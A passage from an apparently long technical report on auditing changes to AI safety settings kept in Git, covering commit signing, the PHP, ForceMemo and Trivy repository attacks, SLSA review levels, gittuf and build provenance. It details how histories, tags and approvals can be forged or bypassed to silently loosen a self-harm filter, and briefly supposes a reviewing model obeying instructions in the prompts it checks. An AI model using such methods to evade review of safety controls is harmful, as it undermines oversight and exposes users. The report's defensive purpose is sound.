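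These figures look worse than current practice because the sample favours older projects, and people don't go back to sign old commits. About half of new commits in 2023 had a signature, though that probably includes signatures made by GitHub itself. The 2.0% still matters more than it may seem to, because an unsigned commit in A's name is suspicious only if A always signs. If A signs only some commits, the unsigned one could be a forgery or just one that A didn't bother to sign.

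A company knows its employees, can give each of them a key, and can set GitHub to refuse any commit to the main branch that isn't signed and verified. A volunteer project often can't do this, so the open-source figures are a poor guide to what happens inside an AI company. They do suggest that signing won't become universal without a rule requiring it, and Holtgrave and colleagues found that signing was rarer in projects with more committers. Even with such a rule, a commit made on GitHub's website and signed by GitHub is accepted. An administrator can also turn the rule off, so the company needs a record of changes to it.

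### The move from SHA-1 to SHA-256

The signature covers the files through hashes, which most Git repositories still compute with SHA-1, an older function than SHA-256. In 2017, researchers produced a collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A more flexible attack existed by 2020, and Chacon, who co-founded GitHub, estimates that a collision now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars.

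The attacker has to make both files in advance. A dishonest engineer could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get a colleague to sign a commit containing the first, and later swap in the second. The signature would still pass. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as an existing honest one, so commits that A made in good faith are safe from this attack.

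Git has been able to use SHA-256 since 2020 (Corbet, 2025, *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*), but the work to let old and new repositories exchange commits is unfinished. In October 2025, the developer doing almost all of this work estimated that it would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done. Git's developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0 and have no plan to drop SHA-1. Version 3.0 isn't out yet. The preview Nesbitt described on 2 December 2026 is for the third-last release before it. GitHub still didn't support SHA-256 repositories in September, according to DeployHQ, which sells deployment software.

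Chacon thinks the switch will cost a great deal and achieve almost nothing. He points out that nobody has demonstrated an attack on Git that uses a SHA-1 collision, and that Git already has protections against the known collision attacks. He may be right about most software, but safety configuration is slightly different because the suspect may be the developer, which writes the files and could afford to prepare two with the same SHA-1 hash. Even so, both files would need stretches of odd-looking data, which would be hard to hide in a short list of thresholds. A company that can't wait for Git 3.0 could put the settings file's SHA-256 hash in the commit message, where the signature covers it.

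### The signed threshold change

Suppose the company requires signatures and an auditor finds a valid one on A's commit. The auditor can be confident that someone with A's key signed a snapshot that sets the self-harm threshold to 0.90, and that the threshold in the parent commit's snapshot is 0.70. The written reason also comes from A, or at least from whoever used A's key. If A denies making the change, GitHub's record of the push and the company's login records may show whether someone else was using A's account.

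B appears nowhere in the commit, because the platform stores approvals separately. The commit also doesn't show that 10% of traffic got the new value at 10:00 and the rest at 16:00. A feature-flag service may have controlled the rollout without any commit. If an engineer restored 0.70 on Wednesday through the same service, the latest value in the repository would still be 0.90.

The auditor also can't be sure that A's commit is the latest one, or that it will be on the list at all. A Git branch is a movable pointer to a commit, and Git doesn't sign these pointers (Nesbitt, 2026). Someone who controls the server could move the pointer back to Sunday's commit and present it as the newest. That commit has a threshold of 0.70 and a valid signature, so every check would pass, and the auditor would learn of A's change only from someone who had kept a copy of it.

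## How have attackers forged or rewritten repository histories?

Anyone with enough access can move a Git branch to a different commit, and committers can enter any name and date. Attackers have exploited both. In March 2021, someone added two commits to the PHP programming language's source code under the names of its leading developers. In March 2026, one group replaced the latest commits in hundreds of Python projects, and another redirected almost every version tag of a popular security tool. A control that would have stopped one of these attacks might not have stopped the others.

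### PHP: two "typo fixes"

Early on Sunday 28 March 2021, a commit with the message "[skip-ci] Fix typo" arrived on git.php.net, the server that PHP's developers ran to host its source code. It listed Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP, as both author and committer. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reproduces the 11 added lines, which would have let a stranger run code on any web server that used this version of PHP. The message ended with "Signed-off-by: Rasmus Lerdorf", which is ordinary text that anyone can type, not a digital signature.

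Nikita Popov, one of the main maintainers, undid the change about five hours later and revoked Lerdorf's access. Seven hours later, the same code reappeared in a commit under Popov's name. Another maintainer, Levi Morrison, removed it within two hours, and no released version of PHP ever contained it.

Popov first concluded that "everything points towards a compromise of the git.php.net server", in a statement quoted by Sophos. He thought so because the log of gitolite, the program that controlled access to the repository, had entries for all the neighbouring pushes but none for the two malicious ones. It looked as if the attacker had broken into the machine and written to the repository directly.

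On 6 April, Popov told the developers' mailing list that he no longer believed this. He hadn't known that the server also accepted pushes over HTTPS with a username and password, bypassing gitolite. The web server's log recorded both pushes, the first under the username "rasmus" and the second under his username, "nikic". Before the second push, the attacker tried three wrong usernames for Popov and got in within minutes of trying the right one, so the attacker probably already had the password.

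Popov suspected that the user database had leaked from master.php.net, another server running very old software, but he couldn't explain why someone with the database would need to guess usernames. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) adds that the database stored passwords as hashes that are easy to reverse.

The gitolite log was accurate but didn't cover every push, and this gap misdirected the investigation for a week. Despite the later correction, CNCF's *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks, still describes the route into the server as unknown.

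### ForceMemo: the latest commit replaced

A Git server can require every push to add to a branch's existing history. Without that requirement, a forced update can point the branch to a commit that doesn't build on the old one, which then no longer appears in the branch's history.

*ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) describes a campaign that used forced updates on more than 240 repositories between 8 and 13 March 2026. Sharma works at StepSecurity, the security firm that discovered the campaign. The attackers had stolen developers' GitHub credentials with malware hidden in code editor extensions. In each project they took the newest commit, added malicious code to a Python file and forced the altered version onto the main branch. They kept the original message, author and author date, and the list of commits was no longer than before, so a maintainer who glanced at it would have seen the familiar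 last entry.

But they didn't disguise the committer date, which showed when they had recorded the altered version. In a project called request_validator, the author date was 24 April 2017 and the committer date was 10 March 2026. Among the nine commits that Sharma lists, the smallest gap between the two dates was 33 days. Many of the forged commits also had "null" as the committer's email address.

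The gap in dates is useful but weak evidence. Git sets a new committer date whenever someone amends a commit, so legitimate projects have such gaps too. A more careful attacker would have faked the committer date as well.

GitHub's event records were better evidence. For a project called django-restful-admin, they include a push at 21:58:02 UTC on 10 March, with the identifiers of the branch's latest commit before and after the push. Anyone could compare the two commits and find the malware at the end of one file. The record was right about the time and content but misleading about the person, because the attackers pushed from the project owner's account. The public feed is limited to 90 days, so an auditor who looked there in July would have been too late to find the event.

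### Trivy: version tags moved to forged commits

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Many developers run it through trivy-action, an add-on for GitHub's automation service, and choose a version by its tag, such as 0.33.0. A tag is a name for one commit, and by default anyone who can push to the repository can move it to another commit. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to move almost every tag in trivy-action. *Trivy Under Attack Again* (Burckhardt, 2026) counts over 10,000 automation files on GitHub that refer to the add-on. Those that used an affected tag ran the attackers' code the next time they started. The code stole passwords and keys, then ran the real scan so that the results looked normal.

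These forgeries were more careful than ForceMemo's. For each tag, the attackers looked up the original commit and copied its author, committer, message and both dates. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* notes that the forged commit behind tag 0.24.0 wasn't on the main branch, so anyone who reviewed only that branch would have found nothing wrong.

Some inconsistencies remained. Commits dated 2021 or 2022 had a parent from March 2026, which is impossible. Each forged commit changed a single file, whereas the originals had usually changed several. For a version from 2020, GitHub's release page showed no later commits on the main branch, although there should have been hundreds.

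The attackers' commits also lacked signatures. GitHub had signed the originals with its own key when the maintainers merged them on its website, and the attackers couldn't reproduce those signatures. But GitHub just omitted its "Verified" label, without showing a warning, so to notice the change, a user would have had to know that the commit behind 0.24.0 used to be signed. CrowdStrike links to the signed original and the unsigned copy, which makes the difference obvious, but its engineers had started investigating because of suspicious scripts on customers' machines, not because of anything in the history.

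Sources differ on whether the attackers moved 75 or 76 tags. Burckhardt, who works at the security firm Socket, reported on 20 March that they had moved 75 of 76, and he lists all 75. CrowdStrike downloaded every tag and found that 76 of 77 were malicious. GitHub's official advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), also gives 76 of 77. Both counts leave one clean tag, 0.35.0, so they differ only because CrowdStrike found one more tag than Socket did. CrowdStrike doesn't name the extra tag. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives 76 in its own timeline and 75 where it draws on Socket's analysis.

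The time of the change is harder to settle. The advisory starts the exposure at about 17:43 UTC, but according to a footnote, that was the earliest suspicious activity in the maintainers' audit log. ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) puts the malicious tags at 22:08, which must be too late for at least some of them because Socket's scanner had been flagging malicious versions since 19:15. Outsiders struggled to establish the time because, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, a forced update to an existing tag leaves no trace in GitHub Archive, a public collection of GitHub events. The ForceMemo attackers had moved branches, which GitHub's public events did show.

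Sources also disagree about why the 0.35.0 tag survived. The advisory credits immutable releases, a GitHub feature that locks a version's tag after release. The maintainers had turned it on shortly before they released 0.35.0. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* treats the surviving tag as a strong argument for the feature. Burckhardt's explanation is that the attackers' script probably skipped the tag because it already pointed to the commit they used as the base for all their forgeries. If so, the attackers never tested the lock, and the tag's survival is not evidence that it works.

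During the clean-up, the maintainers deleted the poisoned tags but couldn't create new ones with the same names, because GitHub had come to treat the poisoned tags as immutable too. They had to publish the genuine versions under names starting with "v". This is better evidence that the lock works, but it also shows that the lock protects whatever the tag points to when the lock takes effect. An "Immutable" badge on a version from 2021 therefore doesn't show that the tag still points to the commit from 2021. Burckhardt suspects that the attackers used the lock deliberately to make repairs harder.

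### How common are rewritten histories?

Most people who rewrite a repository's history aren't attacking anyone. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive copies of 111 million Git repositories in Software Heritage, an archive that copies public code at intervals and keeps the old copies. It counted a repository as altered if a commit in one copy was missing from the next, and found 1.22 million, or 1.10%. The true share is probably higher, since the archive misses any change that somebody reverses between two visits. The PHP attack wouldn't count as an alteration, because the attacker only added commits.

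Developers often tidy up a proposed change before a colleague merges it, and branches for such proposals accounted for 37.57% of the alterations. Another 9.56% were on branches where a bot updates the outside software that a project uses. Main branches, which other people rely on, accounted for 11.39%. About 3.4% of projects with 100 to 999 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) had an altered history, against 0.3% of those with one star or none. People and bots most often altered files for building and configuring software, so a rewritten configuration file isn't suspicious in itself.

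Some developers rewrite history to remove a password or key they published by mistake. The study found about 75,000 repositories that had lost files whose names suggested such secrets. Rapaport and colleagues doubt that rewriting history achieves much here, because somebody may already have copied the secret. The owner has to replace it anyway, which makes the old one harmless.

Changes to licences are more worrying for anyone who wants to know which rules applied in the past. Rapaport and colleagues found altered licence files on the main branches of 32,169 repositories. Where their software could identify both the old and new licences, 79% of the changes were minor, but 14% replaced the licence with a different one. Someone who downloads such a project today would think it had always had the new terms. A company could change its safety rules in the same way, making the new rules look as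 if they had always applied.

The study can't distinguish malicious rewrites from harmless ones, and most of either kind go unnoticed. A user can notice a rewrite only by fetching the project both before and after the change. Automated systems often download a fresh copy each time, so they have nothing to compare it with. Rapaport and colleagues built a tool, GitHistorian, that checks a project against the archive's older copies, but it works only for public code.

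### Which controls would have helped?

The table gives a judgement on each control for each attack. "External log" here means a record of pushes that the attacker can't edit.

| Control | PHP | ForceMemo | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required signatures | Probably prevents it, if the rule covers HTTPS pushes | Prevents it unless the thief can also sign | Stops the forged copies, if the rule covers tags |
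| Ban on forced updates | No effect | Prevents the replacement, but not an ordinary new commit | Prevents it, if the ban covers tags |
| Independent copies | Show that nobody rewrote the earlier history | Reveal the replaced commit and allow a repair | Reveal where each tag used to point |
| External log | Identifies the accounts | Gives the time and both commits | Gives the time and both commits, if it covers tags |

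Several of these answers depend on whether the control covers every route into the repository. If PHP's developers had added a signature check to gitolite, the attacker's HTTPS pushes would have bypassed it, as they bypassed the rest of gitolite. After the attack, the developers moved to GitHub and required two-factor login, but according to PHP.Watch they only encouraged commit signing.

BoostSecurity argues that required signatures would have blocked the Trivy attack. That seems right for the commits the attackers made, but they might have adapted. An attacker with full access to an account could have made the edits on GitHub's website and got GitHub's signature, though only under that account's name, not one copied from somebody else. The release process that the attackers hijacked also had access to one of the project's signing keys, and a key adds little protection if the same break-in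 exposes it.

A ban on forced updates can get in the way of repairs. In its *Git ransom campaign incident report* (2019), GitHub told victims of an earlier attack that they could restore a repository with a forced push if they had a full, current copy of it. An administrator must therefore be able to lift the ban, and someone else should get a notice when that happens. Microsoft (2026) likewise advises companies to check their audit logs for unexpected changes to released versions.

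Users of other people's code can protect themselves by referring to a commit by its full identifier instead of a tag. In the Trivy case, this worked except for people who had chosen a commit from before April 2025, because that commit fetched a second component by tag, and the attackers had moved those tags too. The identifier also has to belong to a genuine commit. One of the attackers' changes replaced a reference in Trivy's release process with a full identifier, which would have looked like a security improvement to a hurried reviewer, but the identifier belonged to a commit they had forged under the name of Vercel's chief executive.

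### The same acts in a prompt repository

All three attacks were on ordinary software, so what follows is inference about prompts and filter settings.

An attacker who copied the PHP attack would add a commit in Engineer B's name that raises the self-harm threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, with the message "Fix typo". PHP's maintainers caught the original malicious commit quickly, partly because its code blatantly ran text sent by strangers and even contained the word "REMOVETHIS". A changed digit in a threshold, or a missing "not" in a system prompt, is much harder to notice and could pass for a real typo fix.

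In the ForceMemo version, an attacker would replace Engineer A's latest commit with one that sets the threshold to 0.95 and keeps A's message and author date. Security firms noticed the 2026 attacks partly by watching for malware activity, such as contact with a strange server. Loosening a filter causes no such activity. The service would run as usual, and the only symptom would be that more harmful messages get through. A company would therefore depend more on checking the history of its safety settings than it does for ordinary code.

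The Trivy version might be the hardest to spot. If the service loads whichever commit has the tag "production", an attacker could move that tag back to a prompt from March with fewer restrictions. Required signatures wouldn't help, because the old commit is genuine, A's signature on it is valid, and the main branch hasn't changed. Users would see something like what happened with Grok in July 2025, when old instructions came back, although xAI blamed a code update and not a moved tag. The company could avoid this by having the service load a commit by its full identifier and recording every change to which commit it loads.

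An innocent rewrite would also cause trouble. If A removes a leaked password from an old commit, all the later identifiers change, and the one that an auditor wrote down on Monday disappears from the branch. Removing a password is a legitimate reason to rewrite history, but it could also hide a change to a threshold made at the same time. For a repository of safety settings, it seems better to forbid rewriting and replace the password. That doesn't work for personal data, such as a user's private message pasted into a prompt as an example, because it can't be replaced. In that case the auditor should compare the old and new histories before the company deletes the old one.

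None of this restrains the company itself, which can lift its own bans and sign with its own keys. Its private repository won't be in Software Heritage. An auditor could ask for a daily list of the commit that each branch and tag points to. The list would take little work to produce and would reveal most rewrites and moved tags, but it would miss a tag that somebody moved and restored between two lists. Trivy's tags were wrong for only about 12 hours, so a daily list might not have caught them.

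## How can a reviewer's approval be proved?

In the invented threshold change, Engineer B approved the new value of 0.90, but A's signed commit contains no record of B. A signs the commit before B has read it, and adding B's approval afterwards would invalidate A's signature. Proof of B's approval therefore has to come from outside that commit.

### Where platforms and projects keep approvals

On GitHub, A proposes the change in a pull request, a page where colleagues can read a change before it joins the main branch. B clicks to approve it, and GitHub stores both the approval and the rule requiring it in its own database. Nesbitt points out that such rules aren't copied with the repository, so an auditor who receives a full copy can't tell from it whether the company required a review. An administrator could switch the rule off, push a commit and switch it on again. Only the platform's audit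 log would show this, and whoever controls the platform could alter that log.

Some projects instead put the reviewer's name in the commit message, in a line such as "Reviewed-by: Engineer B". The line is copied along with the repository, but A can type it without asking B. If A signs the commit, the signature covers the line but proves only that A's key signed a claim about B. The line is no better as evidence than the "Signed-off-by: Rasmus Lerdorf" line in the PHP attack.

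The platform's record is stronger because B had to log in, but it depends on the platform's software working correctly. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a flaw that let people without an approved pull request merge changes into a branch that required reviews. GitHub fixed this by no longer combining approvals from different pull requests.

### SLSA's four levels

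SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a Linux Foundation specification for producing software securely. Version 1.2 added a Source track, which sets requirements for how an organisation changes its source code. The older Build track covers how software is made from that source. SLSA (2025) announced the final text of version 1.2 on or around 24 November 2025, when comments on the last draft closed. According to SLSA's *What's new*, nothing changed between that draft and the final text. A working draft of the next version, from January 2026, still listed 1.2 as current.

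SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels, each of which includes the ones below it. The last column applies them to A's change.

| Level | Main requirement | What an auditor gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in version control | Fixed identifiers for the versions with 0.70 and 0.90 |
| 2 | Preserve the history of branches and tags, and have the platform issue provenance for each new version | Evidence of when 0.90 reached the main branch and who put it there |
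| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules continuously | Evidence that, for example, A's change passed the required tests |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | Evidence that a second person agreed to 0.90 |

SLSA's contributors had put off two-party review because they couldn't agree on whether to include it. SLSA (2025) explains that they returned to it because it was their strongest control against many of the ways to tamper with source code. They made it Level 4, the top level, so that a project with a single maintainer could still reach Level 3. An AI company has enough staff for a second person to review changes, so it seems reasonable to expect Level 4 for the settings that protect its users.

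The detailed rules require B's approval to cover the final version, so if A edits the change during the review, someone has to review the edit too. The approval applies only to a particular repository and branch. If B approved 0.90 for a test branch, A would need a new approval to put it on the main branch. The platform must also show B clearly what will result from accepting the change. That could be difficult for prompts, because a reviewer who sees an edited template may not see the rendered prompt.

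A SLSA level doesn't cover versions from before the organisation adopted it. A company that began requiring two-party review in September can't use that requirement as evidence about a threshold changed in June. If a new version reaches the branch while a control is disabled, the record of that control restarts from a later version. An auditor may not notice the restart, because the length of a control's unbroken record is only a possible future addition to SLSA's summaries. A control that restarted yesterday can therefore look the same as one that has run for a year.

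### What a Level 4 label can leave out

An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from policies, including two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside software that a project uses, and bots that move code between repositories. Yet the threat list in SLSA's specification recommends that two people review every change, even one that a robot wrote. An auditor should ask which robots are exempt and whether any of them can edit prompts or thresholds.

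SLSA also lets an organisation remove content from the history without leaving a public record of what it removed, but only to meet legal or privacy requirements. That would cover a user's private message, though probably not a leaked password. The organisation must document its removal procedure, but SLSA only recommends logging each removal and involving a second person, and the logs may be private.

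SLSA leaves the format of the provenance that Level 2 introduces to each platform, and one of its examples is a "TBD attestation". An auditor comparing two companies on different platforms may therefore have to learn two formats.

SLSA does define a common format for a summary, a short signed statement of the level that a version has reached. The permitted values run from SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_0 to SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3, with nothing for Level 4. A platform that followed this list literally would have to report a version with two-party review as Level 3, which looks like an oversight. A company can add its own label, beginning with ORG_SOURCE_, but the company also decides what that label means. The auditor needs the underlying provenance for proof that B approved the change.

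All these statements come from the platform, so they are only as reliable as the platform and the people who run it. SLSA also says that its controls can't directly stop a producer who sets out to harm its own users.

### gittuf: approvals signed by the reviewer

gittuf is an open-source tool that puts the rules and approvals in the repository and has people sign them. Its design comes from Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*. The repository's owners sign a policy that states whose keys may change which branches, tags and files, and how many of them must agree. For the threshold, the policy might require two out of Engineers A, B and C for any change to the main branch.

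gittuf also keeps a log of changes to branches and tags. Whenever A pushes a commit, A's computer adds a signed entry with the branch's name, the commit it now points to and the hash of the previous log entry. If someone who controls the server drops or reorders entries, the log no longer matches the copies that A's colleagues hold. This fills the gap left by Git, which doesn't sign branch pointers.

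Before A can push the threshold change, B signs an approval with three items in it:

- the name of the branch
- the commit it points to now
- the hash of all the files as they will be after the change.

The approval uses the hash of the files because B can't know the final commit's hash, which depends on when the commit is created. The second item prevents someone from reusing an old approval to return the branch to an earlier state.

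Anyone with a copy of the repository can then check the change. Their software finds the policy that was in force, confirms that A's key was on the list, looks for B's approval and compares the hash in it with the files that A pushed. According to gittuf's *design-document.md*, the check ignores an approval signed with the same key as the log entry, so A can't fill both roles with one key. If B leaves the company and the owners remove B's key from the policy, B's earlier approvals remain valid, because the software checks them against the policy in force when B gave them.

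Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on the repositories of Git and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers. Storage grew by less than 4%, and checking a push took 0.59 seconds or less on average. A repository of prompts and thresholds is usually far smaller, so the added storage and time shouldn't deter anyone. They also analysed seven past attacks, without re-creating them, and concluded that gittuf would have protected against all of them. Their analysis relies on the early theory, which Popov later withdrew, that someone had broken into PHP's server. The conclusion probably still holds, since a person with stolen passwords wouldn't have had the developers' signing keys.

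### Is gittuf better than trusting the platform?

gittuf gives an outsider better evidence, but the platform is better at preventing harm. GitHub can refuse a change that lacks an approval, whereas gittuf may detect it only after the push. If the service loads new settings within seconds, a colleague's check an hour later comes too late. The company would have to run the check in the software that deploys the settings, so that an unapproved threshold never goes live.

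gittuf also works best when everyone uses it. If Engineer C pushes with ordinary Git, the log gets no entry for that push, and the gap lasts until a gittuf user updates the same branch. The design document, last modified in May 2025, admits that the software doesn't follow the design exactly and doesn't automatically verify new log entries when it downloads them. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* describes the project's promotion by the Open Source Security Foundation, which hosts it, but "incubating" still means that it has some way to go.

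The policy can also leave gaps, because gittuf accepts a change signed with any key if no rule covers the branch or file. Suppose the company protects the file "filters.yaml" but has no rule for the branch. An engineer could get the necessary approval to move the thresholds to a new file, then edit that file without anyone else's approval. A rule for the whole branch would prevent this.

An easier arrangement lets B keep clicking GitHub's button while an app turns each click into a signed approval. gittuf verifies these approvals with the app's key, not B's (*addgithubapp.go*). Such an approval proves that the app recorded a click from B's account, so an intruder in that account could produce one without B's signing key. It is still better than an unsigned database row, because anyone who later edits GitHub's records can't alter the signed copy.

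Neither system does much to restrain a company that controls all the keys and can have its employees sign everything again. An auditor should therefore obtain the owners' public keys and a copy of the log before the company has anything to hide.

### Edits after approval

Suppose B approves 0.90, and A then adds a commit that makes it 0.95. GitHub's *About protected branches* calls this "hijacking" a pull request. One optional GitHub setting cancels approvals when someone pushes new commits, and another requires a person other than the last pusher to approve the latest push. Without them, GitHub could show B's approval beside a number B never saw. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends turning on the first setting. In gittuf, the approval for 0.90 fails automatically because the hash of the files is different. It also fails if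 a colleague's unrelated change reaches the main branch first, because the starting commit no longer matches, and B then has to sign again.

SLSA describes a subtler trick, in which A switches the self-harm filter off in one commit and back on in a second commit in the same pull request. Reviewers normally look at the combined difference, which would show no change to the filter. After an ordinary merge, the first commit is part of the main branch's history, and anyone who can choose which commit the service loads could pick it. SLSA solves this by squashing each pull request into a single commit, so that nothing enters the history without review.

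### Changes to the approval rule

An administrator who briefly switches off the review requirement doesn't need to forge an approval. SLSA includes this case in its threat list, but its answer is that auditors shouldn't accept a platform's claims unless they trust its controls on administrators. According to Nesbitt, an attacker got into an administrator's account at Gentoo, a Linux project, in 2018 and pushed malicious commits that stayed on the main branches for eight to ten hours. The review rules didn't stop the attacker because the same administrator role controlled them. In May 2025, someone also circumvented xAI's review process.

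A company can limit these powers on the platform. For example, GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting that lets a company choose who may dismiss a review. This stops A from dismissing a colleague's objection, although an administrator can still change who has that permission.

gittuf checks a new policy against the old one. If the current policy requires two of three owners to sign any new policy, one owner can't reduce the requirement to a single signature. Guix, a system for installing software, applies the same principle in a simpler form. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that each commit contains a list of authorised keys, and that Guix accepts a new commit only if its signer was on the list in every parent commit. An outsider therefore can't add a key and use it in the same commit. One authorised person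 could still add an accomplice, though, because Guix asks for one signature and gittuf can ask for several.

Exceptions to the rule need as much care as the rule itself. SLSA warns against exempting documentation from review by exempting every file ending in ".md". That ending marks Markdown, a text format that is also convenient for prompts. A company that stored its system prompt in Markdown and used this exemption would let one person edit its most important safety text without review.

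### Two accounts and unread approvals

One person with two accounts can defeat any system that counts accounts. SLSA makes the organisation responsible for ensuring that nobody controls several accounts with review rights, including bot accounts. Someone who can change the code of a bot that approves pull requests effectively has two votes. gittuf has the same weakness because it counts keys. It also encourages people to keep separate keys for separate roles, which is good practice, but the policy mustn't list two of one person's keys as approvers for the same branch. An auditor needs a list that matches every key and bot to an employee, preferably from the personnel department rather than the engineers who wrote the policy.

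A genuine approval can also be worthless if B approves the change without reading it. B may trust A and have twenty other requests waiting. A stronger signature wouldn't help, because B did approve the change. SLSA lists blind approval, collusion between two trusted people and misleading changes as separate threats that it doesn't currently address.

There is little evidence on how many flaws review catches. SLSA's *Threats overview*, an old draft, mentions the "hypocrite commits", flawed changes that a researcher deliberately proposed to the Linux kernel. Two-person review caught most of the flaws but not all. The draft gives no figures, and reviewers of kernel code may catch more or fewer flaws than reviewers of prompts. A reviewer can easily see that a threshold has changed from 0.70 to 0.90, but to judge the change they need to know which messages score between those numbers, and the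 pull request may not include any examples.

A company could ask B to describe what the change will do, such as "the filter will miss more messages about self-harm". This wouldn't prove that B had thought about the change, but the description would be harder to write without reading it. An auditor can also check the time between the request and the approval. If B approved a rewritten prompt of several thousand words after 20 seconds, the auditor should ask B about it.

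### AI agents as authors and reviewers

In July 2026, GitHub told users that Copilot, its AI assistant, could only comment on a pull request and that its reviews didn't count towards required approvals. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default and still in public preview, that lets Copilot approve changes. According to GitHub's instructions, if the option is turned on, Copilot's approval counts towards required approvals as a teammate's would.

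SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If A raises the threshold and Copilot approves, the change may satisfy GitHub's rule for one approval but wouldn't reach SLSA's Level 4, because only one human has agreed to it. Someone reading "approved: 1 of 1" in the record couldn't tell that the approver was a program. The company should at least record whether each approver was a person or a program, and for safety settings it seems wise not to count a program's approval.

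The case is less clear when an AI agent writes the change. If A asks Copilot to create the pull request, GitHub doesn't count A's approval, so somebody else has to approve. This stops A from using Copilot as a second identity. But if B is the only person who reads the change, it still falls short of Level 4 on a strict reading, because Copilot isn't a trusted person and two humans would have to review its work. A could be one of them if A has read what Copilot wrote. SLSA doesn't specify whether asking for a change counts as agreeing with the result, and A might have asked for "fewer false alarms" without mentioning a number.

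SLSA's exemption for trusted robots fits such agents poorly. It requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent's code may be well protected, but its behaviour depends on the instructions one person gives it.

gittuf can tell a person from an agent only if they have separate keys. An agent that runs on A's computer and signs with A's key is indistinguishable from A. A company that gives each agent its own key can allow it to propose changes while keeping it off the list of approvers.

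AI review could still be valuable as an extra check. A model doesn't get tired and might notice a missing "not" on the fortieth page of a prompt. But the text under review consists of instructions to an AI model, and a reviewing model might follow some of them instead of assessing them. This risk is speculative, but it is another reason to keep the model's opinion separate from the approvals that count.

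### An approval statement for the threshold

A good approval statement for the invented change might look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
branch:     main
from:       commit 9be2...
to:         files 5d1f...
change:     self-harm threshold 0.70 to 0.90; filter acts less often
rollout:    Monday 7 September 2026, 10% of traffic at 10:00, all at 16:00
reason:     filter stops people asking for help
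author:     Engineer A (human; no AI agent used)
approver:   Engineer B (human)
rule:       two people from the approved list, policy version 12
approved:   09:40 UTC
signature:  (made with B's own key)
```

The first three lines correspond to the items in a gittuf approval, and the hashes match A's commit. Software can check these lines automatically. The remaining lines add to what a gittuf approval contains. Software should generate the description of the change by comparing the two versions, since A could describe it wrongly, by accident or on purpose. B's signature covers every line above it, so nobody can later widen the rollout in the statement or replace the reason.

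The rollout needs its own line because the settings file may not mention it. B might have agreed to try 0.90 on 10% of traffic without knowing about the plan for 16:00. If a feature-flag service controls the percentage, the files would have the same hash in both cases. The time is only as reliable as the clock on B's computer unless an independent service confirms it.

The return to 0.70 on Wednesday needs a new statement, with B or another colleague as approver. This could delay the fix if harmful replies are getting through and nobody is available to approve. A company may reasonably let one engineer tighten a filter alone in an emergency and have a second person review the change afterwards. Such a change wouldn't meet Level 4, which requires two people to agree beforehand. gittuf can't express the exception, because its rules depend on which branch or file someone changes, and raising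 a threshold changes the same file as lowering it.

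## Can build provenance cover prompts, thresholds and moderation rules?

B's approval contains a hash of the files in the repository, but users depend on the copy that the servers load. Usually a script collects the settings, packages them and sends them to the servers. Engineer A could get 0.90 approved, put 0.95 in a file on a laptop and upload that file instead. A's signature and B's approval would still pass every check, because neither covers the upload.

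Software companies have the same problem with programs. SLSA cites an attacker who published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that wasn't built from its supposed source code. Another attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage area from which users of Codecov, a testing service, downloaded its software. Build provenance is a record that links a released file to its source and the process that made it, so anyone who checks the record can spot a file that came from somewhere else.

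### The parts of an attestation

Build provenance usually takes the form of an attestation, a signed statement about an identified item. The open framework in-toto defines a common layout for such statements. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each one four parts:

- the type, which identifies the version of the layout
- the subject, which lists each item by name and hash
- the predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim that follows
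- the predicate, which holds the claim itself.

Because the subject includes a hash, the statement applies only to the exact bytes that were hashed. The predicate type lets statements with the same layout hold different content, so one can hold a build record, another a test result and another B's approval.

The signature is stored outside the statement, in an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). An example in JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* has three fields: the encoded statement, a label for its format, and a list of signatures, each with a key identifier. A checker verifies the statement's exact bytes before interpreting them, which avoids the re-encoding fault in older versions of gitsign.

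SLSA's predicate for build records has two halves. The "build definition" identifies the type of build, the external parameters (whatever the person who started the build could choose, such as the repository and branch) and the resolved dependencies (the exact files or commits that the build fetched). The "run details" identify the platform that ran the build and can include start and finish times, logs and other by-products. Neither half has a standard field for the author or the approver, so an auditor has to follow the commit's hash back to the repository to find them.

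### Build levels 0 to 3

SLSA's Build track grades how far anyone can rely on the provenance. The last column applies each level to the packed threshold file.

| Level | Main requirement | Protects against | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | A can upload any file |
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as packing the wrong commit | A can easily write a false record |
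| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes after the build | A can't replace 0.90 with 0.95 in the finished file without failing the check |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from them | Tampering during the build | A's packing script can't steal the key or interfere with someone else's build |

SLSA warns that its Level 3 doesn't protect against a dishonest administrator of the build platform. An AI company that runs its own platform could therefore sign provenance for a build that never happened. It could use an outside platform instead, though that would mean showing its confidential prompts to another company.

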